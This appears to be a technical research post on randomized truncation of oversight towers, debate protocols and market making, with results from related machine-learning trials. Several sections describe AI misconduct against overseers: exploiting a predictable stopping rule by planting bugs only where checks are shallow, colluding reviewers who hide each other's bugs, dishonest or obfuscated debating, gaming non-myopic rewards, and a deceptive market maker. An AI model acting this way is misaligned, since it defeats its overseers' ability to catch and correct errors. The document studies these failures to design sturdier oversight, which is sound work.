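*Completeness* means that an honest Alice does well. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. (If each condition fails on a fraction γ of questions, this holds for at least 1 − 2γ of them.)

An example with d = 5 and the four-subclaim argument with ρ = 2 shows why the rewards have to grow. If Bob is honest, he agrees with Alice from the start, she gets the initial reward of 1/64, and all the later rewards are zero. If he instead says the true main claim is certainly false, he can avoid any expected loss in the consistency checks by halving his error each time, from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and so on, until it is only 1/32 at the human check. That check has full weight, so by lying he loses 1/32 on average and saves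 only 1/64. If all the rewards had the same weight, he would save 1 and lose 1/32, so he would be better off lying.

The general proof adds up the same quantities. Let e_k be Bob's error about the claim in round k. If Alice always picks the subclaim where he is most wrong, stability limits his expected gain in round k to r^k × (ρ × e_(k−1) − e_k), which equals r^(k−1) × e_(k−1) − r^k × e_k. When the rounds are added up, these terms cancel in pairs, much as the corrections of a tower do, and Bob always loses more than he gains by lying about the main claim.

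*Soundness* means that a dishonest Alice does badly. For any strategy of hers, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

(her probability of answering correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated, so instability can lead the protocol to reject a true claim but doesn't help a false one. The error η can be as small as we like, but the size of the circuit that computes Bob's strategy grows as

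q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question and each step may consult Alice's own strategy. To be useful, η has to be well below the margin of 1/ρ^(d+1). With q = 4, ρ = 2 and d = 5, an η of 1% of the margin makes this expression about 17 trillion times n, before an unspecified constant. This is only an upper bound, and a trained Bob might need much less. But the proof constructs Bob using the correct answers, which nobody has for the hard questions, so ordinary training would have to find him in some other way. In an early test with small language models, Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found that training did not produce truthful reasoning.

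### Deeper debates give a weaker signal

The margin of 1/ρ^(d+1) is all that an honest Alice can count on, and it shrinks with every level. For ρ = 2 and d = 5 it is 1/64. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, it takes 64² = 4,096 debates to bring the standard error of the average down to the size of the margin. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Depth d | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
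|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 130 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 10 | 7,500 | 4.2 million | 18 trillion |

Payoffs may vary less than this, especially if Bob is usually confident and right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a lower count, proportional to ρ^d, for the number of debates before training gets a useful signal. Their count is lower because it covers the debates needed to see a rare event, such as Bob catching a flaw, rather than to measure a small average among noisy payoffs. By their measure, ordinary recursive debate with random choices needs q^d debates, which is 1,024 for q = 4 and d = 5, compared with on the order of 32 here.

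The engineer could make the tree shallower by splitting each claim into more subclaims. A tree with 1,024 basic claims needs five levels if each claim has four subclaims, but only two if each has 32. But Bob's work includes the factor 2^(3q), which rises from 4,096 to about 8 × 10^28 as q goes from 4 to 32. So neither very deep nor very wide trees are practical under these bounds.

### Stopping a prover–estimator debate at random

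With ρ = 2, the rewards double every round, as roulette weights do when s = 0.5, but for a different reason. Roulette weights make up for runs that stop early. In prover–estimator debate, every run reaches the last round, and the rewards grow so that lying is unprofitable.

Nobody appears to have proposed random stopping for this protocol, but its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that after each round the debate ends with probability 1 − s. It reaches the human check with probability s^d, so that reward needs an extra weight of 1/s^d. For s = 0.5 and d = 5, this is 32:

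| Round | Original weight | Chance of reaching the round | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 8 |
| 0 (human check) | 1 | 1/32 | 32 |

Without the new weights, each round would count equally on average, and the growth that keeps Bob honest would disappear. In the example where he spreads out his lie, his expected loss from lying would fall from 1/32 to 1/1,024, while he would still save 1/64. With the new weights, any pair of strategies has the same average payoff as before, so the guarantees about averages still hold, as long as the players can't tell in advance which round will be the last.

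However, the variance of the payoff rises by a factor of about 27 if the rewards, before weighting, are uncorrelated and equally variable from round to round. The engineer therefore needs about 27 times as many debates for the same precision. An average debate now lasts two rounds instead of six, so the total number of rounds is about nine times as high. Only one debate in 32 reaches a human, but there are so many more debates that the number of human checks falls by only 14%.

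No other value of s would reduce the total number of rounds. As in a tower, the best probability to choose for reaching a level is roughly proportional to the size of its contribution divided by the square root of the work it takes. In debate, the contributions grow with depth while each round takes about the same amount of work, so the best plan is to play every round.

The engineer could instead play every round but count only one reward, either the initial reward or one from a later round, chosen at random with probability proportional to its original weight. She would multiply the unweighted reward by the sum of the weights, 127/64, to keep the average the same. No payoff could then exceed about 2 in size, as in the original protocol, whereas random stopping allows payoffs above 40. But this saves no debating, and under the same assumptions it triples the variance. She could save about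 one round in six by ending the debate after the round she drew, but that would not make up for the extra variance.

None of this extends the protocol to unlimited depth. As the depth d grows, the guaranteed margin of 1/ρ^(d+1) tends to zero for any ρ above 1, and reweighting can only preserve that margin. Rescaling the payoffs to keep the margin fixed would make the weight of the human check grow without limit, and an infinite debate would never reach that check.

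## Who should decide when oversight stops?

Randomized truncation gives the right average only if the content of a run doesn't depend on where the run stops. If the engineer rewards an AI system according to the outcome, it may learn to exploit her stopping rule. Suppose the system that writes her programs can tell in advance which runs will end at level 0, perhaps because she schedules deep runs at night. Suppose it then plants a serious bug only in the programs those runs check. With s = 0.5, half of all programs contain a bug, and each of these gets her unaided guess of 0.5. The rest are sound, and the Russian roulette estimates still average 0.9 over all programs. But the correct average is 0.55, because the limit verdict is 0.2 for a buggy program and 0.9 for a sound one.

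She can prevent this by tossing the coins only after the system has submitted its program. The system can then adapt to her stopping rule but not to the result of the tosses, so the estimate is again unbiased for the programs it writes. An unbiased estimate does not ensure that the rule encourages the system to write good programs.

### A last round that everyone knows

Game theorists have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how knowing when a game will end affects the players. In a common version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the last round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, and there is no later round in which to punish it. If both players will defect in the last round anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same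 reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on games that included ten-round dilemmas with an announced ending. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave quite differently. Affonso found, for instance, that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over a few generations.

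An overseer sometimes wants to prevent cooperation. Two AI systems that review each other's code could cooperate by keeping quiet about each other's bugs. A known last round would help the overseer here, because the final reviewer has no future favors to lose by reporting a bug. But a known last round weakens oversight if the system under review needs to behave well only while someone can still punish it.

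### What a random ending changes

If a game continues with probability s after each round, the players reach the round after next with probability s², and so on. With payoffs u_0, u_1, u_2 and so on, the expected total is

u_0 + s × u_1 + s² × u_2 + …

This is also the value of an endless game to a player who gives each round's payoff s times the weight of the previous round's. A random ending is therefore equivalent to discounting for a player who cares only about the expected total payoff. Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games, introduced in 1953, end at random in this way.

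Backward induction can't start in such a game because no round is known to be the last, but future payoffs matter less as s falls. Suppose each player in the dilemma above cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − s), while defecting now is worth 5 + s/(1 − s), so cooperation is stable only if s is at least 0.5. If the coin always has the same bias, the players also can't tell when the end is near. If the engineer caps the depth to limit the cost, there is a known last level again.

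Language models respond to random endings in different ways. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through round 15 among models that did not know when the game would end, though they could also send each other messages. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance of the game ending after each round. When that chance rose from 10% to 25%, Google's model became less likely to resume cooperation after a defection, and at 75% it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving over the same initial increase, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

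How far ahead an agent plans also matters. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, analyzes infinitely repeated games with discounting. Under certain assumptions, agents that learn to predict their opponents and plan ahead eventually play close to an equilibrium of the whole game. Agents that look only one round ahead would ignore s and can be expected to reach only an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

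Reweighting undoes the discounting, so every round counts fully on average. This makes deep checks a stronger deterrent, but it could also help reviewers collude. Two reviewers who would not find mutual silence worthwhile at s = 0.3 might find it worthwhile once their later rewards are weighted more heavily.

### Penalties at levels that are rarely reached

Suppose a lie gains an AI system 1 point and only a check at level 6 can expose it. With s = 0.5, a run reaches that level with probability 1/64. If the penalty is P, lying is worth 1 − P/64 on average, so P must exceed 64 to deter it. Roulette weights provide this automatically: a penalty slightly above 1, multiplied by the weight of 64, is enough. (The growing rewards in prover–estimator debate similarly keep lying unprofitable.)

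If the engineer caps penalties at 10, lying costs an average of 0.16 and still gains 0.84. In general, a cap of 10 deters lies that surface by level 3, where the penalty needs to exceed 8, but not lies that surface at level 4 or deeper. Multiplying the cap by ten extends deterrence by only about three levels. Raising s does more, though it makes runs longer:

| s | Chance of reaching level 6 | Penalty must exceed | Average levels below the top |
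|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 64 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 9 |

If each level branches into b others instead of forming a chain, and whole levels are stopped at random, the expected cost is finite only when the probability of continuing, s, is below 1/b. The penalty for a lie that surfaces at level 6 must then exceed b^6, which is 64 for b = 2 and 15,625 for b = 5. An overseer who knew that lies always surfaced at level 6 could send one run in eight straight there and stop the others at the top. The penalty would then have to exceed only 8, and the average depth would be 0.75 levels. But a system that learned this would choose lies that surface at level 7.

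Large penalties also fall on honest systems by mistake. If the check at level 6 wrongly finds a lie 1% of the time, an honest system facing a penalty of 64 loses only 0.01 per run on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.8. Dishonest systems may also take a long time to learn that lying lowers their average reward. One that lies 64 times has a 37% chance of never being caught, in which case training will have rewarded every lie.

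### Scoring everyone against the last participant

At least one published mechanism uses random stopping to encourage honesty. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, consider questions whose answers nobody can ever check. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and add their own. After each prediction, the market closes with probability α. The last prediction then stands in for the true answer, and each earlier participant earns more the more they moved the prediction toward it.

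A participant might try to mislead whoever comes last, so the last k participants get a flat fee instead of being scored. Every scored participant is then at least k steps from the end, and their influence on the final prediction shrinks roughly as (1 − δ)^k, where δ measures how informative each participant's private evidence is. The influence of the base answer in a contracting tower fades in the same way. If the designer wants about 20 scored participants and k = 5, she sets the stopping probability α to 1/25. Each participant then has an 82% chance of being scored.

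Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when k is large enough. The proof assumes the participants share the same prior beliefs and that their pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. Copies of one AI model would probably violate the second assumption, because they tend to make the same mistakes. There are also other equilibria. If everyone repeats the same prediction, nobody improves on anyone else and the scored participants earn nothing, which is less than they would earn by being honest. But if everyone swaps "yes" and "no", nobody can detect it from the scores.

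*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) criticizes Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's earlier design for a market that closes at a random time and pays out at the closing price. The paper calls such a market a bubble because nothing outside it determines what the asset is worth. The design appeared to succeed in markets on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of outcomes correctly and whose organizers eventually paid out at final prices. But the traders had thought they were betting on the actual replications, so the result is little evidence about markets where traders know the closing price will determine their payout. An oversight tower has the same weakness if AI systems are judged only by its last verdict, and occasional checks against known answers would help.

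### Letting debaters pay to continue

Participants often have information about whether another level would be useful, and a coin flip ignores it. In one early form of debate, each side had an equal chance of choosing which claim to pursue next. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so the debate never reached anything the judge could check. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with *recursion payments*. After each round, both debaters state whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater gives up the points and chooses the next claim. If both would, one of them is chosen at random.

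Beth Barnes explained in an online discussion how this defeats circular arguments. The judge trusts a claim only if both debaters accept it or one of them defends it successfully. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 100 + 100 = 150, and supports this with an argument that only leads back to the same claim. The honest debater answers 200 and spends no points. If the dishonest debater spends none either, the judge is left with two unsupported answers. If he does spend them, he loses points every round without reaching anything the judge can confirm. An answer that rests on an infinite argument therefore loses to one with a finite argument, and draws with one that has no argument.

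The payment for each round has to be small. If winning is worth 1 and the payment is 0.05, an honest debater who is sure of winning will pay for up to 19 rounds, so she won't defend a true claim that takes 25. Recursion payments also don't help with obfuscated arguments. If one false claim is hidden among 1,024, the honest debater would pay 0.5 over ten rounds for about one chance in 1,024 of finding it.

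When participants can stop the process, the judge also has to interpret their decision to stop. Under earlier rules by Barnes and colleagues, the debate ended at a depth limit or when nobody challenged the remaining objections. If nobody challenged them, the judge was to assume that each conceded objection was more likely than not to be valid. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, so a concession may mean little. The right inference depends on how debaters choose what to concede, which depends on what the judge will infer.

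### Letting each debater name a depth

In another informal proposal, the debaters say how deep the checking should go before it starts. The example is a submarine that must stay watertight at a depth of one kilometer. A simulation with nanometer detail would take ten thousand years, so the person in charge asks each debater for a resolution beyond which the result no longer changes. One debater says every simulation finer than 1 centimeter will show that the design is watertight, while the other says every simulation finer than 1 millimeter will show a leak. She runs the simulation at 1 millimeter, where the result must contradict at least one of them.

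In a tower, each debater would name a depth and the engineer would use the larger. If the honest debater's claim is correct, it is also correct at every greater depth, so the dishonest debater can't change the result by naming a larger number. Suppose the question is whether the limit verdict in the running example exceeds 0.8. The honest debater says 3, because the verdict is 0.85 at that depth and keeps rising. A single run answers the question, whereas randomized truncation would need many runs. Even if c were 0.95, the honest debater could ask for 72 levels to get within 0.01 of the limit.

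A dishonest debater could name a depth too large to run. It would help to debate the resulting calculation instead of running it in full, and to penalize debaters according to the depth they request, but the proposal does not specify the incentives. The honest debater also needs to know how quickly the tower's result converges as depth increases.

The method doesn't work if the tower never settles. When every overseer reverses the verdict from the level below, odd and even depths give opposite verdicts, so whoever names the larger number also chooses the verdict. In Shah's circular example, both debaters could truthfully say that the answer is stable from the start, and the tower would still return 150.

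### Continuing until the judge's view settles

Evan Hubinger proposed a different stopping rule in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the market maker, predicts what a human judge will eventually think about a question. A second model, the trader, produces the argument that will change this prediction the most. The market maker then predicts again, and the two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives her view, which becomes the market maker's training target. After training, the developers discard the trader and use the market maker alone.

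At each step, the trader is rewarded according to how much it changes the prediction. If the prediction is stable, therefore, no available argument should change it, including arguments nobody has made yet. Hubinger also suggests letting later versions of the trader question earlier ones, so that a later version can earn a reward by exposing an earlier lie.

The trader has to be *myopic*, meaning it cares only about its current step. A trader that planned ahead could alternate between releasing evidence for and against the answer. Ten pieces that each move the prediction by 0.1 would earn 1 in total, even if they canceled out. Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar for each piece of information that changes your mind, and Paul Christiano had rejected the idea because the liar could split the information into ever smaller pieces. Hubinger argues that most other approaches also need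 some form of myopia, and that checking for planning within a conversation may be easier than checking for it across conversations.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, implemented the method with language models in both roles and no human judge. Each run stopped when the last three predictions lay within 0.2 of each other, or after ten judgments. On a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose between the first and final answers by an average of 2.7 percentage points for OpenAI's models, 5.0 for Meta's and 6.1 for Alibaba's. On a test about justice, accuracy fell slightly for OpenAI's models. Some of the gains may come from letting the model reason for longer. Both roles used the same model, and the study did not test deliberately deceptive traders.

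Their stopping rule would work well in the running example, where it stops at 0.85. If c were 0.95 instead, the first three verdicts would be 0.5, 0.52 and 0.539. The process would stop there, although the limit would still be 0.9. The judge's view can also be stable for reasons unrelated to the arguments. One commenter imagined a message that makes the judge run out of the room, after which no argument can change her mind.

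Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection with an example about coins. Suppose 60 of 100 coins show heads, and the judge can look at only one at a time. She estimates the total by counting the heads she has seen plus half of the coins she hasn't. If the trader always eventually shows her every coin, the market maker should predict 60 immediately and never change that prediction, so the trader earns nothing. The trader does better by showing a random coin on some steps and nothing on others. The market maker then can't predict which coins the judge will have seen, and each new coin moves its prediction by about half a head. The state in which the market maker tells the truth is therefore unstable.

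Hubinger replied that this trader isn't myopic in his sense. Its strategy works only because it affects what the market maker learns to predict, and a myopic trader would take the market maker's behavior as given. Shah doubted that training would produce a myopic one, and guessed that the market maker wouldn't converge to the truth even with unlimited data. Hubinger agreed that avoiding rewards for foresight doesn't guarantee myopia, and suggested using tools that inspect the models' internal workings.

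Shah also argued that debate can handle larger problems than market making. If the judge can add only two numbers, a debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers takes about ten rounds. In market making, a trader would have to show her about a thousand additions, because she has no reason to trust its claim about the sum of half the list. Hubinger replied that traders could cite the market maker's own predictions for shorter lists, which training would make accurate for the shortest lists first and then for longer ones. Shah pointed out that this works only if the subquestions get smaller. Otherwise the market maker could use the false claim "2 + 5 = 8" to justify "8 − 5 = 2", and vice versa.

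Hubinger also considered what the market maker would do with a question that takes the judge far longer to settle than any in training. He thought current methods would most likely produce a deceptive model. He guessed that a model honestly trying to predict the judge's view might average over a random number of steps, with longer runs less likely. That would be unweighted random stopping, which with s = 0.5 gives 0.633 in the running example instead of 0.9.

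### Continuing until nobody has anything to add

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of an AI system take turns adding information at a price until one expects to earn more by staying silent. A human evaluator then uses everything she has learned to judge how much each contribution improved her decision.

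Judging information only at the end changes how much each piece earns. In one of their examples, an event initially has a 10% chance. A true but misleading fact raises the evaluator's estimate to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. She scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If she pays for information as soon as she sees it, the misleading fact alone is worth 0.31 to her on average, but both facts together are worth only 0.04, so a single seller would leave out the context. If she waits until the end, the misleading fact earns −0.05 and the context earns 0.09, for the same total of 0.04.

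Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn against fixing the number of participants in advance. The rewards aren't zero-sum, so a known group could collude to maximize its total reward. The possibility that another participant will arrive and expose the collusion should discourage this, but if the newcomer is another copy of the same system, it may collude too.

In equilibrium, only the first participant speaks. It gives the information with the highest immediate value among those pieces that no later participant could profitably challenge. But the process can fail when a true claim is expensive to defend. Suppose choosing correctly is worth 1. A cheap fact points to the right choice, another cheap fact seems to refute it, and a third, which would answer the refutation, costs 100. Nobody will pay 100 to defend a claim worth 1, so the first participant stays silent and the evaluator chooses wrongly.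 Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from such failures can't exceed some measure of the cost of defending the correct information.

A random stopping rule would sometimes reach the third fact, whether or not anyone found it profitable to do so. Let 1 be the right choice and 0 the wrong one, so that the verdicts are 0, 1, 0 and finally 1. With s = 0.5, Russian roulette returns 0, 2, −2 or 6, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The expected value is 1, which is correct. The third fact costs 100 but is reached in only one run in eight, so it costs 12.5 per run on average. However, reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take 125 runs, so paying 100 once is much cheaper if the engineer knows that the third fact is needed.

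All of these participant-driven rules assume that dishonest arguments eventually run out. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* acknowledges that if a dishonest player can argue forever, a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. The paper states a preference for the weaker assumption that such arguments are harder to find during training.

### Buying a better chance of continuing

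The engineer could combine payments with random stopping. McLeish's version of the estimator lets the chance of continuing depend on the run so far, so a debater's payment could raise the probability of the next level from 0.5 to 0.9 instead of guaranteeing it. For any given sequence of verdicts, the average would stay correct under the usual conditions, as long as the engineer knew the chance of continuing and never let it fall to zero.

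An honest debater who knew that a lie would be exposed at level 6 could reach that level 53% of the time by paying at every level. The penalty for lying would then need to exceed only 1.9 instead of 64. A dishonest debater could decline to pay but couldn't stop the run. Nobody appears to have tested this design and, as with ordinary recursion payments, an honest debater who can't tell where the flaw is has little reason to pay.

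## Has randomized truncation helped in machine learning?

Randomized truncation has sped up some kinds of training and made others hundreds of times slower. Recent work applies it to preference comparisons and to language-model training. Most of these trials use it to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters. Training takes thousands of small steps, so noise in the gradients partly averages out, but a bias pushes every step the same way.

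### Early trials

Beatson and Adams tested both standard estimators on problems with a long inner loop. One problem was to choose a learning rate for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and judging each rate meant training the network for up to 513 steps. The single-term estimator converged faster than fixed truncation. Running every step gave a slightly better result but took much longer, and Russian roulette converged very poorly. On a larger problem, training a network with 5.9 million parameters to predict Wikipedia text, randomized truncation helped only at first. The method then fell back on the full 257-step computation, and the overhead of tuning made it slightly slower than the ordinary approach.

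The contrast is clearer in *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (Potapczynski, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which tried to remove the bias from two different approximations. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from the values at similar points. Fitting one exactly takes too much computation for large datasets, so people use approximations. The conjugate gradient method solves the equations for the fit step by step, and its error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Random Fourier features approximate the measure of similarity with J random features, and the error shrinks only as 1/J.

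Russian roulette worked well with conjugate gradients. On one dataset it converged in about 100 parameter updates, using an average of 20 or 40 solver steps per solve, while the ordinary truncated version moved away from the best solution. When both versions used about 100 solver steps, roulette's predictions were as good or better in almost all the experiments. It needed three solves per update instead of two, because the gradient multiplies two solutions that have to come from independent runs.

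With random Fourier features, the single-term estimator found better solutions than the biased method but took 100 to 1,000 times as long, even with the stopping distribution that minimizes variance. Potapczynski and colleagues concluded that the estimator was impractical.

*SUMO* applies Russian roulette to models with hidden variables. Training them requires the logarithm of an average over those variables, which the standard method underestimates because the logarithm curves downward. This table compares the two on images of digits and of characters from many alphabets, with the same average number of samples for both (lower scores are better):

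| Average samples | Digits, biased | Digits, roulette | Characters, biased | Characters, roulette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.28 | 85.09 | 104.96 | 104.85 |
| 15 | 84.89 | 84.71 | 104.53 | 104.29 |
| 50 | 84.50 | 84.40 | 103.99 | 103.79 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the training clipped very large gradients, which brings back some bias. *SUMO* does not prove that the estimator's variance is finite, and Chopin and colleagues say it is infinite. A later version doubles the number of samples at each level, which makes the estimator's variance finite but the variance of the amount of computation infinite. With a continuation probability of 0.4, the average amount of computation is finite, but the average of its square is infinite because 4 × 0.4 is above 1. A tower with a branching factor of 2 and s = 0.4 has the same problem, so an engineer could not rely on its average of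 5 overseer calls when planning a budget.

Chopin and colleagues avoid this with estimators based on Taylor series. In an image-reconstruction test, these estimators used 10 samples per estimate on average and had a variance of 90, while the doubling method used 12 and had a variance of 22,400. The image errors were still similar. For a toy problem with 20 dimensions, however, the Taylor estimators would need far more than 100 million samples on average to have finite variance.

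### When training exploits the bias

Another experiment in *SUMO* is more relevant to oversight. The model had to match a target distribution, which involved making the average log probability of its own samples small. The standard method underestimates that quantity, so training lowered the measured score by making the estimate worse instead of making the model better. The score should never be negative, but it kept falling past zero until the model became unstable. Training with the roulette estimator was noisy but converged.

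A tower of fixed depth could fail in the same way. Suppose c = 0.95, and an AI system can write either a buggy program that looks excellent (base answer 0.95, limit verdict 0.2) or a sound one that looks ordinary (base answer 0.5, limit verdict 0.9). After five levels the verdict is 0.78 for the buggy program and 0.59 for the sound one, so training on these verdicts would favor the buggy program. Roulette estimates would favor the sound one on average.

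However, a deeper fixed tower would too. At 19 levels, the average depth of a roulette run with s = 0.95, its verdicts are 0.48 and 0.75. The biased method in *SUMO* also worked once it had enough samples and training pushed part of the model to reduce the bias. This is a good reason to remove most of the bias from a training signal, but randomization is only one way to do that.

### Learning from preferences

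Many training methods ask which of two answers is better instead of asking for a score. Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons*, show how to recover the size of the difference from such answers without bias. Suppose program B is better than program A by a gap g, and a judge prefers B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)), where τ measures how noisy the judge is. Writing q for 1 − p, the gap is

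g = τ × log(p/q) = τ × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …].

Each power is easy to estimate, since p³, for instance, is the probability that three comparisons in a row favor B. Russian roulette could estimate this series, but the engineer doesn't need it, because the estimates of all later terms are zero once two comparisons disagree. The engineer can instead repeat the comparison until the judge's answer changes and add up all the nonzero terms. If the judge picks B three times and then A, the estimate is τ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 1.83τ. This *run-length estimator* needs no weights. It stops when further comparisons couldn't change the estimate, much like descending a tower only when the lower verdict matters.

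Chayti and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations. When the true gap is 1.5τ, the results are as follows, with the second moment divided by the squared gap:

| Estimator | Average comparisons | Second moment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 5.7 | 1.88 | 10.7 |
| Roulette, same comparisons for all terms | 4.0 | 2.07 | 8.3 |
| Roulette, new comparisons for each term | 109 | 1.42 | 154 |

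Roulette is somewhat more efficient than the run-length estimator if it reuses comparisons, because it can stop before the judge's answer changes. But its tail is so heavy that at these settings its moments above the third are infinite, and it occasionally gives extremely large estimates. The run-length estimator's moments are all finite, which matters if the engineer wants a high-probability guarantee or clips large values during training. It also has no stopping probability to tune.

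Both estimators assume that repeated comparisons are independent and that the engineer knows how the judge's error rate depends on the gap. The run-length method also needs more comparisons when the judge is more consistent. It takes about 3 when the gap is 0.25τ and 21 when the gap is 3τ, and it would never stop if the judge were a language model that always gave the same answer.

Removing the bias may not be worthwhile here. Chayti and colleagues used simulated comparisons to test their method on a standard mathematical function and on a small network fitted to diabetes data. On both, a simpler, biased estimate of the gap gave results within 0.01 of the unbiased one's. On the diabetes data, a method that ignored the size of the gap did slightly better, with an error of 0.493 compared with 0.503. They conclude that the experiments "show no practical advantage of unbiasedness", although their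 proofs rely on it.

### Cutting off responses at random

Two other papers use roulette weights to train language models. *PS-PPO* (2026) applies them to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an update normally adds up a contribution from every token (a word or part of a word) in a response. The method uses only the tokens up to a random cutoff and reweights them. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) does something similar when a student model writes responses and learns from a teacher model's feedback on each token. Stopping a response at a random point avoids generating the rest. Both papers prove that the average total update is the same as with full responses.

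Truncating a response is an easier problem than truncating an infinite tower. A response has a maximum length, so the sum has a finite number of terms and the weights are bounded. For example, if a response has ten blocks and continues with probability 0.9 after each, the last block has a weight of only 2.6. Cutting a response short also leaves the earlier tokens and the feedback on them unchanged.

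*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed cutoff instead of a random one. Its objective is a series that stops at the Nth term, where N is the number of attempts the model makes at each question. The gradient estimate is unbiased for this truncated objective, so the objective changes with N. A modification to the practical algorithm, partly meant to reduce noise, moves the cutoff to N − 1.

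### Random depth without weights

*Looped* or *recurrent-depth* language models pass their internal state through the same block of layers several times, so they resemble a tower in which every overseer applies the same rule. Several recent ones use a random number of loops in training, but this is unweighted random stopping. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), each training step draws one depth and applies the usual loss to the final output. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a larger model that runs a 40-layer block between one and four times. At any time, a rotating tenth of the copies training in parallel run the block only once.

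Unweighted stopping makes sense here because the developers want a model that works at many depths, and the average loss over those depths directly measures how well it does. Reweighting would train the model only for the limit. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026), random depth also gave a better validation loss than a fixed depth. Engineers could train overseers in the same way if they wanted them to work reasonably well wherever the tower stops.

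These models are also trained with biased gradients. The models in *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) run for 8 or 32 loops on average, but at most the last eight contribute to the gradient, which keeps training stable. *Best-of-Depth* (2026) departs further from an unbiased average by training on whichever depth gives the lowest loss for each example.

Fixed cutoffs are also common in bilevel optimization, where one training problem sits inside another, as in the learning-rate example. The gradient involves an infinite matrix series like the one von Neumann and Ulam's method estimates. *Your Hypergradient is Skewed* (Bohne, Kazantsev and Polak, 2026) lists methods that approximate this series, all with truncation bias. Its own improvement addresses a different problem, the lopsidedness of the estimates. Averaging over a batch of data suppresses lopsidedness in ordinary gradients, but here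 lopsidedness can grow with depth when the series contracts slowly. Estimates from a deep tower of noisy overseers might become lopsided in a similar way if the overseers' errors multiply.

### Why some trials worked

How fast the corrections shrink seems to matter most. They shrink exponentially for conjugate gradients and much more slowly for random Fourier features. *SUMO* is in between. Its analysis bounds the average squared correction by a multiple of 1/k² after k samples. Under that bound, any stopping rule that guarantees finite variance requires infinite computation on average. The experiments worked without that guarantee, using a stopping rule with a lighter tail to keep the average computation finite.

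Algorithm designers can sometimes choose how fast the error shrinks from level to level. *Quantum Speedups for Sampling and Non-convex Optimization with Stochastic Oracles* (2025) gives a single-term gradient estimator in which each level multiplies the error by c = 0.59 and the cost by b = 1.68. Its continuation probability of 0.5 lies safely between c² = 0.35 and 1/b = 0.59. An engineer with a tower can choose how many reviewers to add, but not how much each one improves the verdict.

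Reusing work also helps. A solver that has run 20 steps has already produced the results for steps 1 to 19, so it can compute all the corrections along the way. In the preference simulations, drawing new comparisons for each term took 27 times as many comparisons as reusing them. A tower may have less to reuse, because adding a level at the bottom can change the findings that every overseer above has to consider.

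Finally, the training has to tolerate noise. Beatson and Adams lower the learning rate when the estimator's second moment is high, so noise slows training instead of destabilizing it. Clipping gradients also helps, but it adds some bias. An engineer who must decide from a single estimate whether to release a program can't use either method.

### What does not carry over to oversight

A numerical solver's twentieth step is the same whether or not there is a twenty-first. An overseer, however, may be more careful if she expects someone to check her work, and may guess if she expects to be last. Her answers would then depend on where the run stops, which biases the estimate. The engineer could hide the stopping point from the overseers, but the last one will know that she has nobody to consult.

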